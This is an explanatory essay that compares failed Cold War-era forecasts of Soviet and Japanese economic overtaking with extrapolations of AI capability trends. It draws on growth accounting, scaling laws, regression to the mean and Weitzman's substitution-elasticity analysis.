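# Lessons from failed economic catch-up forecasts for extrapolating AI capability trends

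## Growth accounting, AI scaling and why they are compared

An economic catch-up forecast projects when a fast-growing country will overtake a richer one. The best-known examples concern the Soviet Union in the 1950s and 1960s and Japan in the 1970s and 1980s. Both economies had grown much faster than the American one, and many economists and futurists extrapolated the trend, but neither country overtook the United States. One explanation comes from *The Myth of Asia's Miracle* (Krugman, 1994), which argued that Soviet output had risen because the state kept adding workers, schooling and machinery, and that growth of this kind was bound to slow.

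Forecasts of AI capability often have a similar form. Researchers plot a measure of what the best models can do against time, find a steady rise and extend it. Over the same years, developers have increased the computing power that goes into each model. In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, an experiment with consultants, data analysts and managers, Merali (2025) puts the increase at about ten-thousandfold between GPT-2 in 2019 and the leading models of 2025.

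To extrapolate a curve that rose as its inputs grew, a forecaster needs to know whether the inputs can keep growing as fast and how much of the rise had some other cause. Economists use a method called growth accounting to separate the part of the rise due to inputs from the rest.

### Splitting growth into inputs and efficiency

Output is what an economy produces in a year, valued at constant prices so that inflation does not pass for growth. The usual measure is gross domestic product (GDP). Capital is the stock of machines, buildings, software and other durable things that people use in production, and labour is hours worked, often adjusted for skill. A production function is a formula that gives output for any amounts of capital and labour. A common one is

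Y = T × K^s × H^(1−s)

where Y is output, K is capital, H is labour and s is a number between 0 and 1. T is total factor productivity (TFP), the output per unit of all measured inputs combined. If T doubles, the same workers with the same machines produce twice as much. Krugman's example of what TFP leaves out is a man who digs a ditch with a bulldozer instead of a shovel: he digs faster, but only because he has more capital.

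Taking logarithms and following the change over time turns this product into a sum, the growth-accounting identity:

growth of output = growth of TFP + (capital share × growth of capital) + (labour share × growth of labour)

Economists do not observe T directly, so they measure everything else and subtract. TFP growth is what remains, which is why it is also called the residual, or the Solow residual after the economist Robert Solow.

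The shares add up to one, and in a market economy they come from costs. A firm in a competitive market rents machines until the last one brings in just what it costs, so capital's share of total costs indicates how strongly output responds to a little more capital. Without such a market, the shares are partly guesswork. Krugman recounts that researchers studying the Soviet Union had to use rates of return from market economies at a similar level of development.

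The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026), the official American release, offers a real case. In 2025 the output of private nonfarm businesses grew 2.6%, their capital 2.7% and their labour 1.1%. Combined inputs grew 1.7%, which implies a weight of about 0.38 on capital and 0.62 on labour. Capital therefore contributed about 1.0 percentage point of the growth, labour 0.7 and TFP 0.8. (The missing tenth is presumably rounding.)

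Earlier years in the same release show why the split matters to forecasters. From 1990 to 2000, output grew 4.0% a year, with inputs supplying 3.1 points and TFP 0.9. From 2000 to 2007, TFP growth rose to 1.3% a year, but output growth fell to 2.8% because inputs grew only 1.5% a year. Hours worked, which had been rising 1.7% a year, almost stopped growing. Anyone who extended the output curve in 2000 would have forecast too much growth, even though efficiency was improving faster than before.

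Slower input growth was enough to cause that slowdown. Diminishing returns are a second problem. If the other inputs stay fixed, each further unit of an input adds less output than the one before. In the production function above, with s at 0.38, labour and TFP constant, and capital and output both starting at 100 units, a second hundred units of capital raises output by 30, a third by 22 and a fourth by 18. Each hundred costs the same, so a country has to set aside an ever larger share of its output to keep its capital growing at the same rate. This is why Krugman concludes that income per head can keep rising only if output per unit of input rises. Sytsma (2025), in *The Dynamics Behind Artificial Intelligence’s Impact on Productivity Growth*, likewise warns that a temporary surge of investment can raise output per hour for a while and mislead people about the long-run path.

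### What the residual contains

TFP is what remains after the subtraction, so it includes every error in measuring the inputs. Abramovitz (1956), in *Resource and Output Trends in the United States since 1870*, compared 1869–78 with 1944–53. American output per head had roughly quadrupled, while combined labour and capital per head had risen only 14%, which implies that productivity rose by about 250%. Since economists knew little about why productivity rises, Abramovitz called its apparent importance "some sort of measure of our ignorance" about the causes of growth.

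His estimate also depended on the weights he gave labour and capital. When he weighted them by their importance in the 1870s instead of the 1920s, inputs per head rose 44% and the rise in productivity fell to 175%, though he thought this second calculation overstated the difference. He listed inputs that the usual measures missed, including education, training, health and research. Spending on these raises later output, as spending on machines does, but if it isn't counted as an input, its effects look like a gain in efficiency.

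Statisticians have since moved some of these items out of the residual. The Bureau of Labor Statistics now counts research and development as capital, and it adjusts hours for the age, education and sex of the workforce. In 2025 the workforce adjustment accounted for 0.4 percentage points of growth. Without it, measured TFP growth would have been about 1.2% instead of 0.8%. The residual still combines new technology with economies of scale, the movement of resources between firms and other things. Its size is therefore weak evidence of invention on its own, because it also depends on these other sources and on how much statisticians count as inputs.

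### How AI developers turn compute into capability

A large language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers split a huge body of text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and have the model predict each token from the ones before it. An algorithm then adjusts the parameters to raise the probability the model gives to the correct tokens.

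Compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train or run a model. Pretraining a standard model takes roughly 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens of text therefore takes about 1.2 × 10^24 operations.

Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Researchers take the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, then average over all the tokens. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one in eight would have a loss of about 2.1. At one in four, the loss would be about 1.4. Some researchers call this quantity log-perplexity.

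A scaling law is a fitted formula that gives the loss as a function of compute, model size and data. Lu (2026), in *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*, sets out the usual form:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss. E is the loss that would remain even with unlimited parameters and text, because nobody can predict text perfectly. A/N^a is the loss added by having too few parameters, and B/D^b is the loss added by having too little text. Researchers estimate the constants from training runs of different sizes.

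With a fixed amount of compute, a bigger model leaves less for data, so there is a best way to divide the budget. Under that division N grows in proportion to C^(b/(a+b)) and D in proportion to C^(a/(a+b)), where C is compute. Substituting these into the formula makes both penalties shrink at the same rate, and the law reduces to

L ≈ E + G/C^k, with k = ab/(a+b)

where G is another constant. The exponent k is small. Lu uses 0.063 as an illustration, and at that value ten times the compute removes between 13% and 14% of the loss above the floor. Halving the loss above the floor takes about 60,000 times the compute.

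AI scaling has always had diminishing returns, and researchers have known this. The scaling law is useful because the returns diminish so regularly, with each tenfold increase in compute reducing loss by the same proportion. Developers have kept paying for more compute because small reductions in loss have come with large gains in what models can do.

Developers also find better methods. Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance, so a method that reaches the same loss with a third of the operations triples it. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. The forum post *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series* gives a rough example, based on a commentator's working numbers rather than measurements. It assumes that better algorithms multiply effective compute by 3 each year and better hardware multiplies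 it by 1.4. Together they multiply it by 4.2 each year, or by ten every 1.6 years, before any increase in spending.

Developers now use large amounts of compute for reinforcement learning (RL) as well as pretraining. In RL, they have a model attempt tasks, such as mathematics problems or programming jobs, and adjust it to make successful attempts more likely. A model learns less per operation in RL than in pretraining because, as *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series* explains, it gets feedback only on its finished answer rather than on every token.

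Inference compute is the compute a model uses when it answers, rather than during training. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in the *International AI Safety Report* that letting models use more of it on intermediate steps before a final answer brings particularly large gains on complex problems in mathematics, software engineering and science. A developer pays for a training run once but pays for inference with every answer. Lu notes that neither RL nor inference has one agreed formula like the law for pretraining.

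### Where the two sets of terms match

| Economics | AI | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | Compute | Compute is really the service that a stock of chips provides. It grows partly because chips improve, which is technical progress in another industry. |
| Labour | Researchers and training data | The usual scaling law includes data and leaves researchers out. |
| TFP | Algorithmic efficiency | Algorithmic efficiency multiplies compute, while TFP multiplies output. Both absorb inputs that nobody counted, such as better data. |
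| GDP | Capability score (loss, a benchmark result, the length of task a model can complete) | GDP adds up goods at market prices. A score has no price and often no natural unit, so "twice as capable" may mean nothing definite. |
| Production function | Scaling law | Researchers can test a scaling law with controlled training runs, which no economist can do with a country. But the law covers only pretraining loss. |

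Doubling TFP doubles a country's output however much capital it already has, but doubling algorithmic efficiency has the same effect as doubling a developer's compute. With Lu's exponent, that cuts the loss above the floor by about 4%. Efficiency gains in AI therefore meet the same diminishing returns as extra compute, though they need no extra chips or electricity. This means the economists' rule of thumb that growth from inputs fades and growth from efficiency lasts cannot simply be applied to AI.

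AI also has no equivalent of cost shares. No market sets separate prices for what compute and algorithms each add to a benchmark score, so researchers have to estimate the weights from how scores differ between models. Their approach is closer to that of economists who estimated weights for the Soviet economy than to that of the Bureau of Labor Statistics, which uses cost shares.

Countries and AI developers also fund their investment differently. A country builds up capital mostly by saving part of its own output. AI developers can pay for compute with money from investors and profits from other businesses, so for a time their compute can grow much faster than the revenue from their models.

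Even so, Lu's conclusion about AI is much like Krugman's. Each further cut in loss takes disproportionately more compute, so scaling can continue only if developers keep getting more compute out of the same energy and money. Lu's "efficiency" includes better chips, so it is broader than algorithmic efficiency.

Other writers use the economists' terms directly. Merali calls algorithmic progress "effectively the Solow residual of AI production". Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, likens AI models approaching human level to a country moving from catch-up growth to frontier growth. A country catching up can grow fast by adopting what the leader already knows, but at the frontier it must discover what it uses. In the interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), he also counts the assumption that inputs will keep scaling at the same rate among the common mistakes of AI forecasters.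 These concerns are independent, since compute could keep growing after models had learned most of what human work can teach them, or stall while they still had plenty left to copy.

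## How the forecasts of Soviet and Japanese overtaking were made

To forecast that one country will overtake another, a forecaster needs the current gap between them and each country's growth rate. The forecasters mostly took both growth rates from the recent past, and the result depends heavily on those rates.

Suppose the leader's output starts at L and grows at a steady rate a, while the follower's starts at F and grows at b. After t years the outputs are L × e^(at) and F × e^(bt). Here a and b are log growth rates: growth of 6% a year is ln 1.06, or 0.058. Setting the two outputs equal and solving for t gives the crossing time:

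T = ln(L/F) / (b − a)

If the leader's output is twice the follower's, the follower catches up in 23 years if it grows 3 percentage points a year faster. A gap of 2 points takes 35 years, and a gap of 1 point takes 69. With no gap, the follower never catches up. The starting ratio matters less, because the time to catch up depends only on its logarithm. With a 2-point gap, a threefold lead takes 55 years to close instead of 35. The growth gap is a small difference between two uncertain growth rates, so an error of one point in either can move the date by decades.

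The same formula gives the time an AI score will take to reach a fixed target, if the score grows exponentially. The target's growth rate, a, is zero, so the score's growth rate is the only one that can be wrong, but halving it still doubles the wait.

### The Soviet forecasts

Krugman recounts that in 1957 the economist Calvin Hoover projected that the Soviet economy might overtake the American one by the early 1970s. Hoover thought official Soviet statistics were exaggerated, but he still put Soviet growth at three times the average American rate.

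Allen Dulles (1959), director of the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), gave Congress a more cautious projection. He estimated Soviet gross national product (GNP, similar to GDP) at about 45% of the American level. Soviet GNP had grown about 7% a year from 1950 to 1958, and he expected 6% a year through 1965. If American growth rose to between 3.5% and 4%, Soviet output would reach about 55% of the American level by 1970. The testimony contains no forecast of overtaking, though people often cite it as an example of Cold War alarm. If his growth rates had continued indefinitely, the two economies would have reached the same size between about 1993 and 2002. To catch up by Hoover's date, the Soviet economy would have had to grow about 6 percentage points a year faster than the American economy from 1959 onwards, compared with about 4 points faster in the 1950s.

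Dulles also rejected a promise by Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, that Soviet industry would pass American industry by about 1970. The two men nearly agreed on Soviet growth. Khrushchev's plan called for industrial output to rise 80% over seven years, or 8.8% a year, and Dulles expected 8% or 9%. Most of the difference between their forecasts came from their assumptions about the United States. Khrushchev put Soviet industry at 50% of the American level and American industrial growth at 2% a year, which means Soviet industry would catch up in about 11 years. Dulles assumed 40% and 4.5%, which gives 22 to 28 years.

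Others were less careful. A newspaper report, *Warn U.S. Can Be Inferior to Reds by '70* (1960), described a study for the army in which a group at Johns Hopkins University warned that Soviet growth could make the United States the inferior power within ten years. The gap also became an issue in that year's presidential election. *Assessing Soviet Economic Performance During the Cold War* (2018) recounts that John F. Kennedy said in the first televised debate that Soviet output was 44% of America's and that he did not want to see it reach 60%, let alone 90%.

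There were sceptics too. Time magazine reported that Morris Bornstein of the University of Michigan told Congress that the Soviet Union had grown fast by putting idle land, workers and technology to use, and now faced the harder task of using them efficiently. Willard Thorp of Amherst expected gains in basic industry to taper off as the country made more consumer goods. Some economists added that 3% growth in the larger American economy meant more additional goods than 6% growth in the Soviet one. This was true at the time (3% of 100 is more than 6% of 45), but it was a weak objection because, at those rates, the Soviet Union would add more goods each year than the United States once it passed half the American level, and would eventually catch up.

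Students encountered the forecast in Paul Samuelson's *Economics*, the best-known American textbook. According to Cafe Hayek's *Growing Fast and Getting Nowhere* (2006), the 1961 edition had a graph that started with American GNP at twice the Soviet level in 1960 and showed a range of growth paths for each country. Even the slowest Soviet growth rate was above the fastest American one. Soviet output could pass American output as early as 1984, or in 1997 if both countries grew as fast as Samuelson thought possible. His range also allowed a crossing after 1997, if Soviet growth was slower and American growth was just as fast.

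The 1970 edition had a similar graph with the same starting ratio. By the 1980 edition, the dates were 2002 to 2012, according to Marginal Revolution's *Soviet Growth & American Textbooks*. The table gives the growth gaps these dates imply, counting from 1960, 1970 and 1980 and assuming American output was twice Soviet output in each of those years.

| Edition | Soviet output passes American output | Years away | Growth gap implied (points a year) |
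|---|---|---|---|
| 1961 | 1984 to 1997 | 24 to 37 | 2.9 to 1.9 |
| 1970 | 2005 at the latest, with the fastest Soviet growth | 35 | 2.0 |
| 1980 | 2002 to 2012 | 22 to 32 | 3.2 to 2.2 |

Almost twenty years passed between the first and last editions in the table, but the forecast time remaining until the overtaking fell by only two to five years.

### The Japanese forecasts

Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist turned futurist, published *The Emerging Japanese Superstate* in 1970. *Japan foreseen as No. 1 Power* (NZPA-Reuter) quotes him as writing that Japan might well have the world's largest GNP "late in the twentieth century or early in the twenty-first". *Japan — The First Superstate* (Aliber, 2011) reports that Kahn expected Japanese output to double by 1975 and again by 1980, and to grow 9% a year on average from 1970 to 2000, reaching nearly 16 times its 1970 level. These figures are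 slightly inconsistent, because 9% annual growth for thirty years multiplies output by about 13. With either multiple, quadrupling in the 1970s leaves growth of only 6% or 7% a year for the next two decades, so Kahn had allowed for some slowdown, but far too little.

In *The Year 2000* (1967), Kahn and Anthony Wiener warned about the weakness of this kind of forecast. They wrote that a "surprise-free" projection, which extends current trends as sensibly as present knowledge allows, could be the most likely of a thousand possible futures and still have less than a 1% chance of coming true. But they also listed 100 innovations as very likely by 2000, and said they would probably agree with 90% to 95% of these estimates. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, reports that a panel of eight experts later judged about 45% of the forecasts accurate.

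Ezra Vogel's *Japan as Number One* followed in 1979. Krugman cites its title and Kahn's as a sign of how seriously people took the prospect of Japanese dominance, but he quotes no overtaking date from Vogel's book.

Krugman works out the dates himself from the position in 1973. Japanese output per person was then 55% of the American level. Over the previous decade it had grown 7.7% a year, against 2.7% in the United States. The formula gives

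T = ln(1/0.55) / (ln 1.077 − ln 1.027) = 0.598 / 0.0475 ≈ 12.6 years

which puts the crossing in 1985. For total output he gives 1998. (His rounded figures, a ratio of 27% and growth of 8.9% against 3.9%, give about 2001.)

By 1992 Japanese output per person had reached 83% of the American level and total output 42%. Krugman projected the slower growth of 1973 to 1992 forward and found that Japan would overtake the United States in output per person in 2002 and in total output in 2047. In the 19 years since 1973, the projected date for output per person had slipped by 17 years. He thought even these dates were probably too early. Other writers were still extrapolating the Japanese trend in the late 1980s. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Predicting Economic Booms in Japan and China*, an essay on three books from those years, calls linear projection a common and often fatal error in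 forecasting.

### Faster growth and an unchanged ratio

Samuelson's later editions are harder to excuse than the 1961 one, because by then the slowdown was public knowledge. In January 1964 the CIA reported that Soviet growth had fallen from between 6% and 10% a year in the 1950s to less than 2.5% in 1962 and 1963. Bad harvests explained much of the fall and growth partly recovered, but one estimate from the time put growth at only about 4% a year for the early 1960s. American growth had meanwhile doubled, from 2.8% a year in President Eisenhower's second term to 5.7% in the four years after Kennedy took office. On those figures the Soviet economy was no longer growing faster than the American one, as the formula required. *Assessing Soviet Economic Performance During the Cold War* points out that a reader could have followed all this from newspaper headlines. The New York Times ran "U.S.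 Increasing Lead Over Soviet" in January 1965.

Over a longer period, the Soviet Union did gain a little on the United States. A 1970 CIA estimate put Soviet output at about 48% of the American level in 1961 and 51% in 1969, which means it grew about 0.8 percentage points a year faster. At that rate, Soviet output would have matched American output in the late 2050s. In a later CIA series, the ratio fell from 58% in 1975 to 55% by the early 1980s.

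*Soviet growth and American textbooks* (Levy and Peart, 2011) found the same problem in textbooks other than Samuelson's. Between 1960 and 1980, American textbooks contradicted themselves by saying that the Soviet economy was growing faster than the American one while keeping the ratio between the two constant. With the growth gaps implied by Samuelson's 1961 dates, an economy at 50% of the American level would have reached between 73% and 89% after twenty years. McConnell's rival textbook put Soviet output at half of American output in 1963, with growth two to three times as fast. Marginal Revolution notes that the 1990 edition still put it at half.

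The ratio was much closer to the CIA's estimates than the growth forecast was. In each edition, the textbook writers kept the ratio roughly in line with the evidence but left the growth forecast unchanged, so the failure of one forecast never led them to revise the next.

Levy and Peart partly blame an assumption that the Soviet economy was efficient and a lack of interest in its institutions. Both accompanied the use of a standard teaching device, the production possibilities frontier, which is a curve showing the most an economy can make of one thing for each amount it makes of another, such as guns and butter. An economy on the curve wastes nothing. Samuelson's 1948 edition placed the prewar Soviet Union on its curve because the country had no unemployment. Once a writer assumes an economy is efficient, the main choice left is how much to consume and invest, and the country that invests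 more should grow faster.

Levy and Peart compared five textbooks and argued against political sympathy as an alternative explanation. Lorie Tarshis and Robert Heilbroner were further to the left than Samuelson, but they wrote more about how the Soviet economy actually worked and did not make his mistake. McConnell, whom Levy and Peart classed as politically neutral, did make it. In Bet On It's *Why Were American Econ Textbooks So Pro-Soviet?*, the economist Bryan Caplan objected that the sample contained no right-wing authors, and guessed that in a wider sample, ideology would predict views of the Soviet economy better than method would. He may be right, because five books are too few to show which cause mattered more, though they do show that left-wing politics did not always produce the error.

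The economist Brad DeLong has defended the forecast as a reasonable use of standard growth theory. Econlib's *The Solow Model and Soviet Growth Optimism* presents his argument and Caplan's objections. The argument starts from a production function like the one in the previous section. Soviet efficiency was below the American level, DeLong argues, but nobody had a strong reason to expect the proportional gap to widen. A totalitarian state could hold down consumption and invest the savings in capital, so in the long run the Soviet Union would have much more capital than the United States, and eventually a larger economy despite its inefficiency. Caplan replied that much of what passed for Soviet investment was waste, and that he would like to see evidence that the textbook writers had reasoned this way.

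The logic holds only if the follower's efficiency is close enough to the leader's. In the standard model, a country that invests twice as large a share of its output as another, with everything else equal, ends up with twice as much capital per unit of output. American data imply a capital weight of 0.38, at which this raises output per worker by about 53%. The follower then overtakes only if its efficiency is at least 77% of the leader's. The model also predicts that the growth gap shrinks as capital builds up, so it does not justify extending a constant gap over decades. It predicts a rising output ratio too, which the textbooks' own figures did not show. DeLong's argument is therefore a fair defence of a forecast made in 1961, but a much weaker defence of one repeated in 1980.

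### Regression to the mean

Pritchett and Summers (2014) raise a different objection that doesn't depend on any theory of the Soviet or Japanese economy. In *Asiaphoria Meets Regression to the Mean*, they argue that forecasters keep treating a country's growth rate as a lasting trait when it is mostly temporary. They give Samuelson's forecast and the expectations about Japan as examples. Regression to the mean is when more ordinary results tend to follow an extreme one, because temporary circumstances helped make the first result extreme.

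They calculated growth in output per person by decade for up to 142 countries and checked how well growth in each decade predicted growth in the next. The correlation between consecutive decades was 0.34 to 0.36 from the 1950s to the 1990s, and 0.24 between the 1990s and the 2000s. Squaring these correlations shows that growth in one decade accounted for only 6% to 13% of the differences in growth between countries in the next. With two decades in between, the correlations were only 0.15 and −0.02.

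The regression coefficient is more useful to a forecaster because it estimates how much of a country's lead over average growth will persist. Pure extrapolation assumes a coefficient of 1. Pritchett and Summers found about 0.3 for the next decade and 0.2 or less beyond that. If a country outgrew the average by 5 percentage points a year, a forecaster should therefore expect it to outgrow the average by about 1.5 points a year over the following decade.

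The table applies the rule to the two famous cases. For the Soviet Union, it starts from output at 45% of the American level in 1959 and past growth of 7%, against 3% for the United States. For Japan, it uses Krugman's 1973 figures.

| Follower's output as a share of the American level | Past gap continues | Gap shrinks to 0.3, then 0.2 of its size | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, total, 1969 | 66% | 50% | 51% |
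| Japan, per person, 1992 | 136% | 69% | 83% |

The regression forecast is almost exactly right for the Soviet Union. For Japan it is too low by 14 points, compared with an error of 53 points for extrapolation. The test is rough because the coefficients describe output per person, while the Soviet figures are for total output, and because no forecaster in 1959 or 1973 could have had decades of data from a hundred countries. Booms also tend to last longer than slumps. For countries growing faster than average, Pritchett and Summers found a coefficient of 0.44, which would raise the two forecasts to 53% and 74%.

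They also looked at how spells of very fast growth end. They used a statistical method to divide each country's history at the years when its growth rate shifted most, and found 28 episodes of per-person growth above 6% a year. The median episode lasted nine years. Of the 21 that had ended, 19 ended in a slowdown, and the median growth rate afterwards was 2.1%, about the world average. One of the 19 was Japan's, which ran from 1959 to 1970, the year Kahn's book came out. Japan's growth then fell from 9.0% to 3.4%.

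The method makes these endings look somewhat more abrupt than they were. It ignores small changes, so it may miss the end of an episode that faded gradually. It also allows no episode shorter than eight years. Neither limitation weakens the case against extrapolation, because the decade-by-decade correlations do not depend on how the episodes are dated.

The exceptions included South Korea, which kept growth above 6% for 29 years, Taiwan, which did so for 32, and China, which had passed 32 years when the data ended in 2010. Extrapolation can also work very well for a rich country growing at an ordinary pace. Denmark grew 1.9% a year from 1890 to 1916. Pritchett and Summers extended that rate to 2010, and the result was within about 1% of actual output per person. Denmark had been growing close to the average all along, so extrapolation and regression to the mean gave nearly the same forecast.

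"Asiaphoria Meets Regression to the Mean" says fast growth slows "mainly, because that is what rapid growth does." Pritchett and Summers are much more confident that it will slow than about when or how. That is enough for a forecaster who can compare a country with a hundred others, but someone extending a curve of AI capability has no similar set of technologies from which to estimate how much progress will slow.

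## Why Soviet growth slowed as capital piled up

Growth that depends on adding capital slows even if a country keeps investing the same share of its output. Krugman shows this with an imaginary country whose workforce stays the same size. Each worker starts with $10,000 of equipment and produces $10,000 of output a year. Capital earns a 40% return, so another $1,000 of equipment adds $400 a year to output. The country invests 20% of its output, which in the first year buys $2,000 of equipment per worker. That equipment adds $800 to each worker's output, so output grows 8%.

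By the time equipment per worker has doubled to $20,000, output has risen only to $14,000. Investing 20% of that output buys $2,800 of new equipment. Diminishing returns have also lowered what each dollar of equipment earns. At a 30% return, the new equipment adds $840, and growth is 6%. At 25%, it adds $700, and growth is 5%.

In each case the growth rate is the share of output invested multiplied by the return on capital. To sustain 8% growth with a 25% return, this country would have to invest 32% of its output, and the return would keep falling.

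### The Soviet accounts

Soviet planners kept investing a larger share of output and drew almost everyone into work, but they could not repeat either increase. *Soviet Economic Growth*, Ofer's 1987 survey, reports that investment rose from 14% of output in 1950 to 33% in 1980, measured in constant prices. Until 1975 the capital stock doubled every eight or nine years. By 1980 nearly 87% of Soviet women of working age were in the labour force, compared with about 60% in the United States.

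Allen (2001), in *The rise and decline of the Soviet economy*, reproduces Ofer's growth accounts. The figures are percentages a year.

| | 1950–60 | 1960–70 | 1970–75 | 1975–80 | 1980–85 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 5.7 | 5.2 | 3.7 | 2.6 | 2.0 |
| Capital | 9.5 | 8.0 | 7.9 | 6.8 | 6.3 |
| Labour | 1.2 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Land | 3.3 | 0.2 | 1.0 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Combined inputs | 4.0 | 3.7 | 3.7 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
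| TFP | 1.6 | 1.5 | 0.0 | −0.4 | −0.5 |

The weights come from the Harvard economist Abram Bergson, who gave labour 0.62, capital 0.33 and land 0.05. The choice matters because capital grew much faster than the other inputs. The CIA gave capital about 0.41, which lowered its estimates of TFP growth by about half a percentage point.

Inputs supplied about 70% of Soviet growth in the 1950s and 1960s, and all of it after 1970. Krugman's summary is therefore too strong for the 1950s and 1960s, since it attributes Soviet growth to inputs and says efficiency growth was by some estimates almost nil. Allen considers Soviet total factor productivity growth before 1970 similar to that of the East Asian economies during their booms.

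The accounts also complicate his explanation of the slowdown. Annual output growth fell by 3.7 points between the 1950s and the early 1980s. Slower input growth explains 1.5 points of this, and the fall in TFP growth explains 2.1. In the early 1980s, capital was still growing 6.3% a year, but output only 2%. Either the Soviet economy had become worse at using its inputs, or extra capital by then added much less output than Bergson's fixed weight implied.

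### Whether the accounts predicted the slowdown

Krugman writes that economists used growth accounting to predict the slowdown long before it became obvious, but he doesn't quote a forecast. He cites a summary of the research by Raymond Powell of Yale, published in Scientific American in December 1968. The CIA had announced the first slowdown almost five years before that, and the larger one didn't come until after 1970.

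Other evidence for Krugman's claim is mixed. Morris Bornstein had rightly told Congress that the Soviet Union was running out of idle resources, but he didn't say how far growth would fall or when. Ofer notes that in 1961 even Bergson, who knew the accounts better than almost anyone, did not rule out that the Soviet economy might overtake the American one fairly soon. Ofer credits a 1969 study with first showing that slower productivity growth, as well as slower input growth, was behind the decline. Some economists gave good reasons to expect a slowdown, but Krugman's article doesn't establish that economists had used the accounts to forecast one.

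Growth accounting also left later forecasters too optimistic. In 1983, users of Sovmod, the leading econometric model of the Soviet economy, projected growth of between 2.3% and 3.3% a year from 1980 to 2000. They assumed TFP growth of 1.1% a year in their central projection and 0.33% in their pessimistic one. Ofer points out that TFP growth had been negative over the previous 15 years, so they were assuming a recovery even in the pessimistic case. Even with good growth accounts, a forecaster has to guess future TFP growth.

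### Weitzman's alternative

Weitzman (1970), in *Soviet postwar economic growth and capital labor substitution*, offered a different reading of the same slowdown. Bergson's fixed weights imply the production function given in the first section, which economists call the Cobb-Douglas function. In that formula, a 9% increase in capital adds about 3% to output if capital's weight is 0.33, whether each worker has one machine or ten. Weitzman instead estimated a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function:

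Y = T × [w × K^(−p) + (1 − w) × H^(−p)]^(−1/p)

The letters Y, T, K and H mean the same as in the Cobb-Douglas function. The weight w sets the relative importance of capital, and p sets how hard it is to replace one input with the other. The elasticity of substitution is 1/(1 + p). If it is 0.4, a rise of only 0.4% in capital per worker cuts capital's marginal product (the output that one more unit of capital adds) by 1% relative to labour's.

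At an elasticity of 1, the formula becomes the Cobb-Douglas function. At 0, the inputs are useful only in fixed proportions, just as a truck without a driver adds nothing. Weitzman estimated an elasticity of 0.403 for Soviet industry.

The effect on growth depends on capital's output elasticity, the percentage by which output rises when capital rises 1%. In the CES function it is

w × K^(−p) / [w × K^(−p) + (1 − w) × H^(−p)]

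Suppose the two weights are equal, the elasticity of substitution is 0.4 (so p is 1.5), and capital and labour both start at 1. Capital's output elasticity is then 0.50, and 8% growth in capital adds 4 percentage points to output growth. If capital per worker rises fourfold, K^(−p) falls to 1/8 and capital's output elasticity to 1/9, or about 0.11. The same 8% growth in capital then adds only 0.9 percentage points. The table extends the example.

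| Capital per worker | Capital's output elasticity | Growth from 8% more capital (points) | Output per worker, CES | Output per worker, Cobb-Douglas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 4.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.26 | 2.1 | 1.30 | 1.41 |
| 4 | 0.11 | 0.9 | 1.47 | 2.00 |
| 8 | 0.04 | 0.3 | 1.54 | 2.83 |

Under Cobb-Douglas, 8% more capital would add 4 points in every row. The CES function also has a ceiling. However much capital the country builds, output per worker in this example can never exceed 1.59 times its starting level unless TFP rises. Krugman's imaginary country would suffer in the same way. By the time its capital per worker had doubled, its growth would have fallen from 8% to about 2.3%, compared with 5.3% under Cobb-Douglas. (The same elasticity, with compute in place of capital and researchers in place of workers, matters for forecasts about AI systems that do AI research.)

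This changes the diagnosis because the residual depends on the weight given to capital. If capital's true contribution is shrinking but its weight stays fixed, economists subtract too much for capital, and the error looks like falling TFP. With a weight of 0.33, capital accounts for 2.1 points of growth in 1980–85. If capital's output elasticity had really fallen to 0.11 and labour's had risen to 0.89, capital and labour together would have contributed only 1.3 points, and TFP would have grown about 0.7% a year instead of shrinking by 0.5%. Weitzman found that TFP in Soviet industry had grown steadily at about 2% a year. On his account, Soviet industry had kept improving its methods at the usual pace, and growth had slowed because there was too much capital for the available workers.

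Bergson later calculated TFP growth using two different elasticities for the Soviet economy, excluding most services. With an elasticity of 1, annual TFP growth fell from 3.6% in the 1950s to 1.8% in the 1960s and 0.3% in the early 1970s. Using an elasticity of 0.5 removes most of that decline, with growth falling from 1.4% to 1.1% and then 0.5% over the same periods.

Weitzman's estimates oddly imply that capital's share of Soviet industrial income fell from 80% in 1950 to 27% in 1978. Ofer thinks it reasonable that the return on capital fell, but not by that much. Weitzman conceded in 1983 that statistics alone could not settle which production function was right. He still thought that, either way, the Soviet Union could restore growth only by relying much more on new technology.

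### Idle workers and machines that build machines

A low elasticity of substitution also helps explain why the Soviet economy grew so fast at first. In 1928 the country had few machines and a large rural population with too little work. Allen describes the extreme case, in which each machine needs a fixed number of workers. While there are spare workers, only capital is scarce, so 10% more capital brings 10% more output. Once everyone has a job, more machines do not raise output.

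In the 1920s, economists at Gosplan, the state planning agency, had a plan to build up capital quickly by using machines to build more machines before using them to make consumer goods. Grigory Fel'dman was its best-known advocate, and the American economist Evsey Domar set out the model for Western readers in 1957. Suppose the machine-building industry keeps a share e of the machines it makes each year, and needs v units of capital to produce one unit of machinery a year. Ignoring wear and tear, its output then grows at a rate of e/v.

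If v is 2, the industry grows 3.5% a year when it keeps 7% of its output and 11.5% when it keeps 23%. At the higher share, consumer industries get fewer new machines at first, but within three years they get more than they would have at the lower share, because the industry that supplies them has grown faster. Labour doesn't appear in the model, so growth never slows. Leaving it out is a fair approximation for a country with millions of underemployed peasants, but not for one with full employment.

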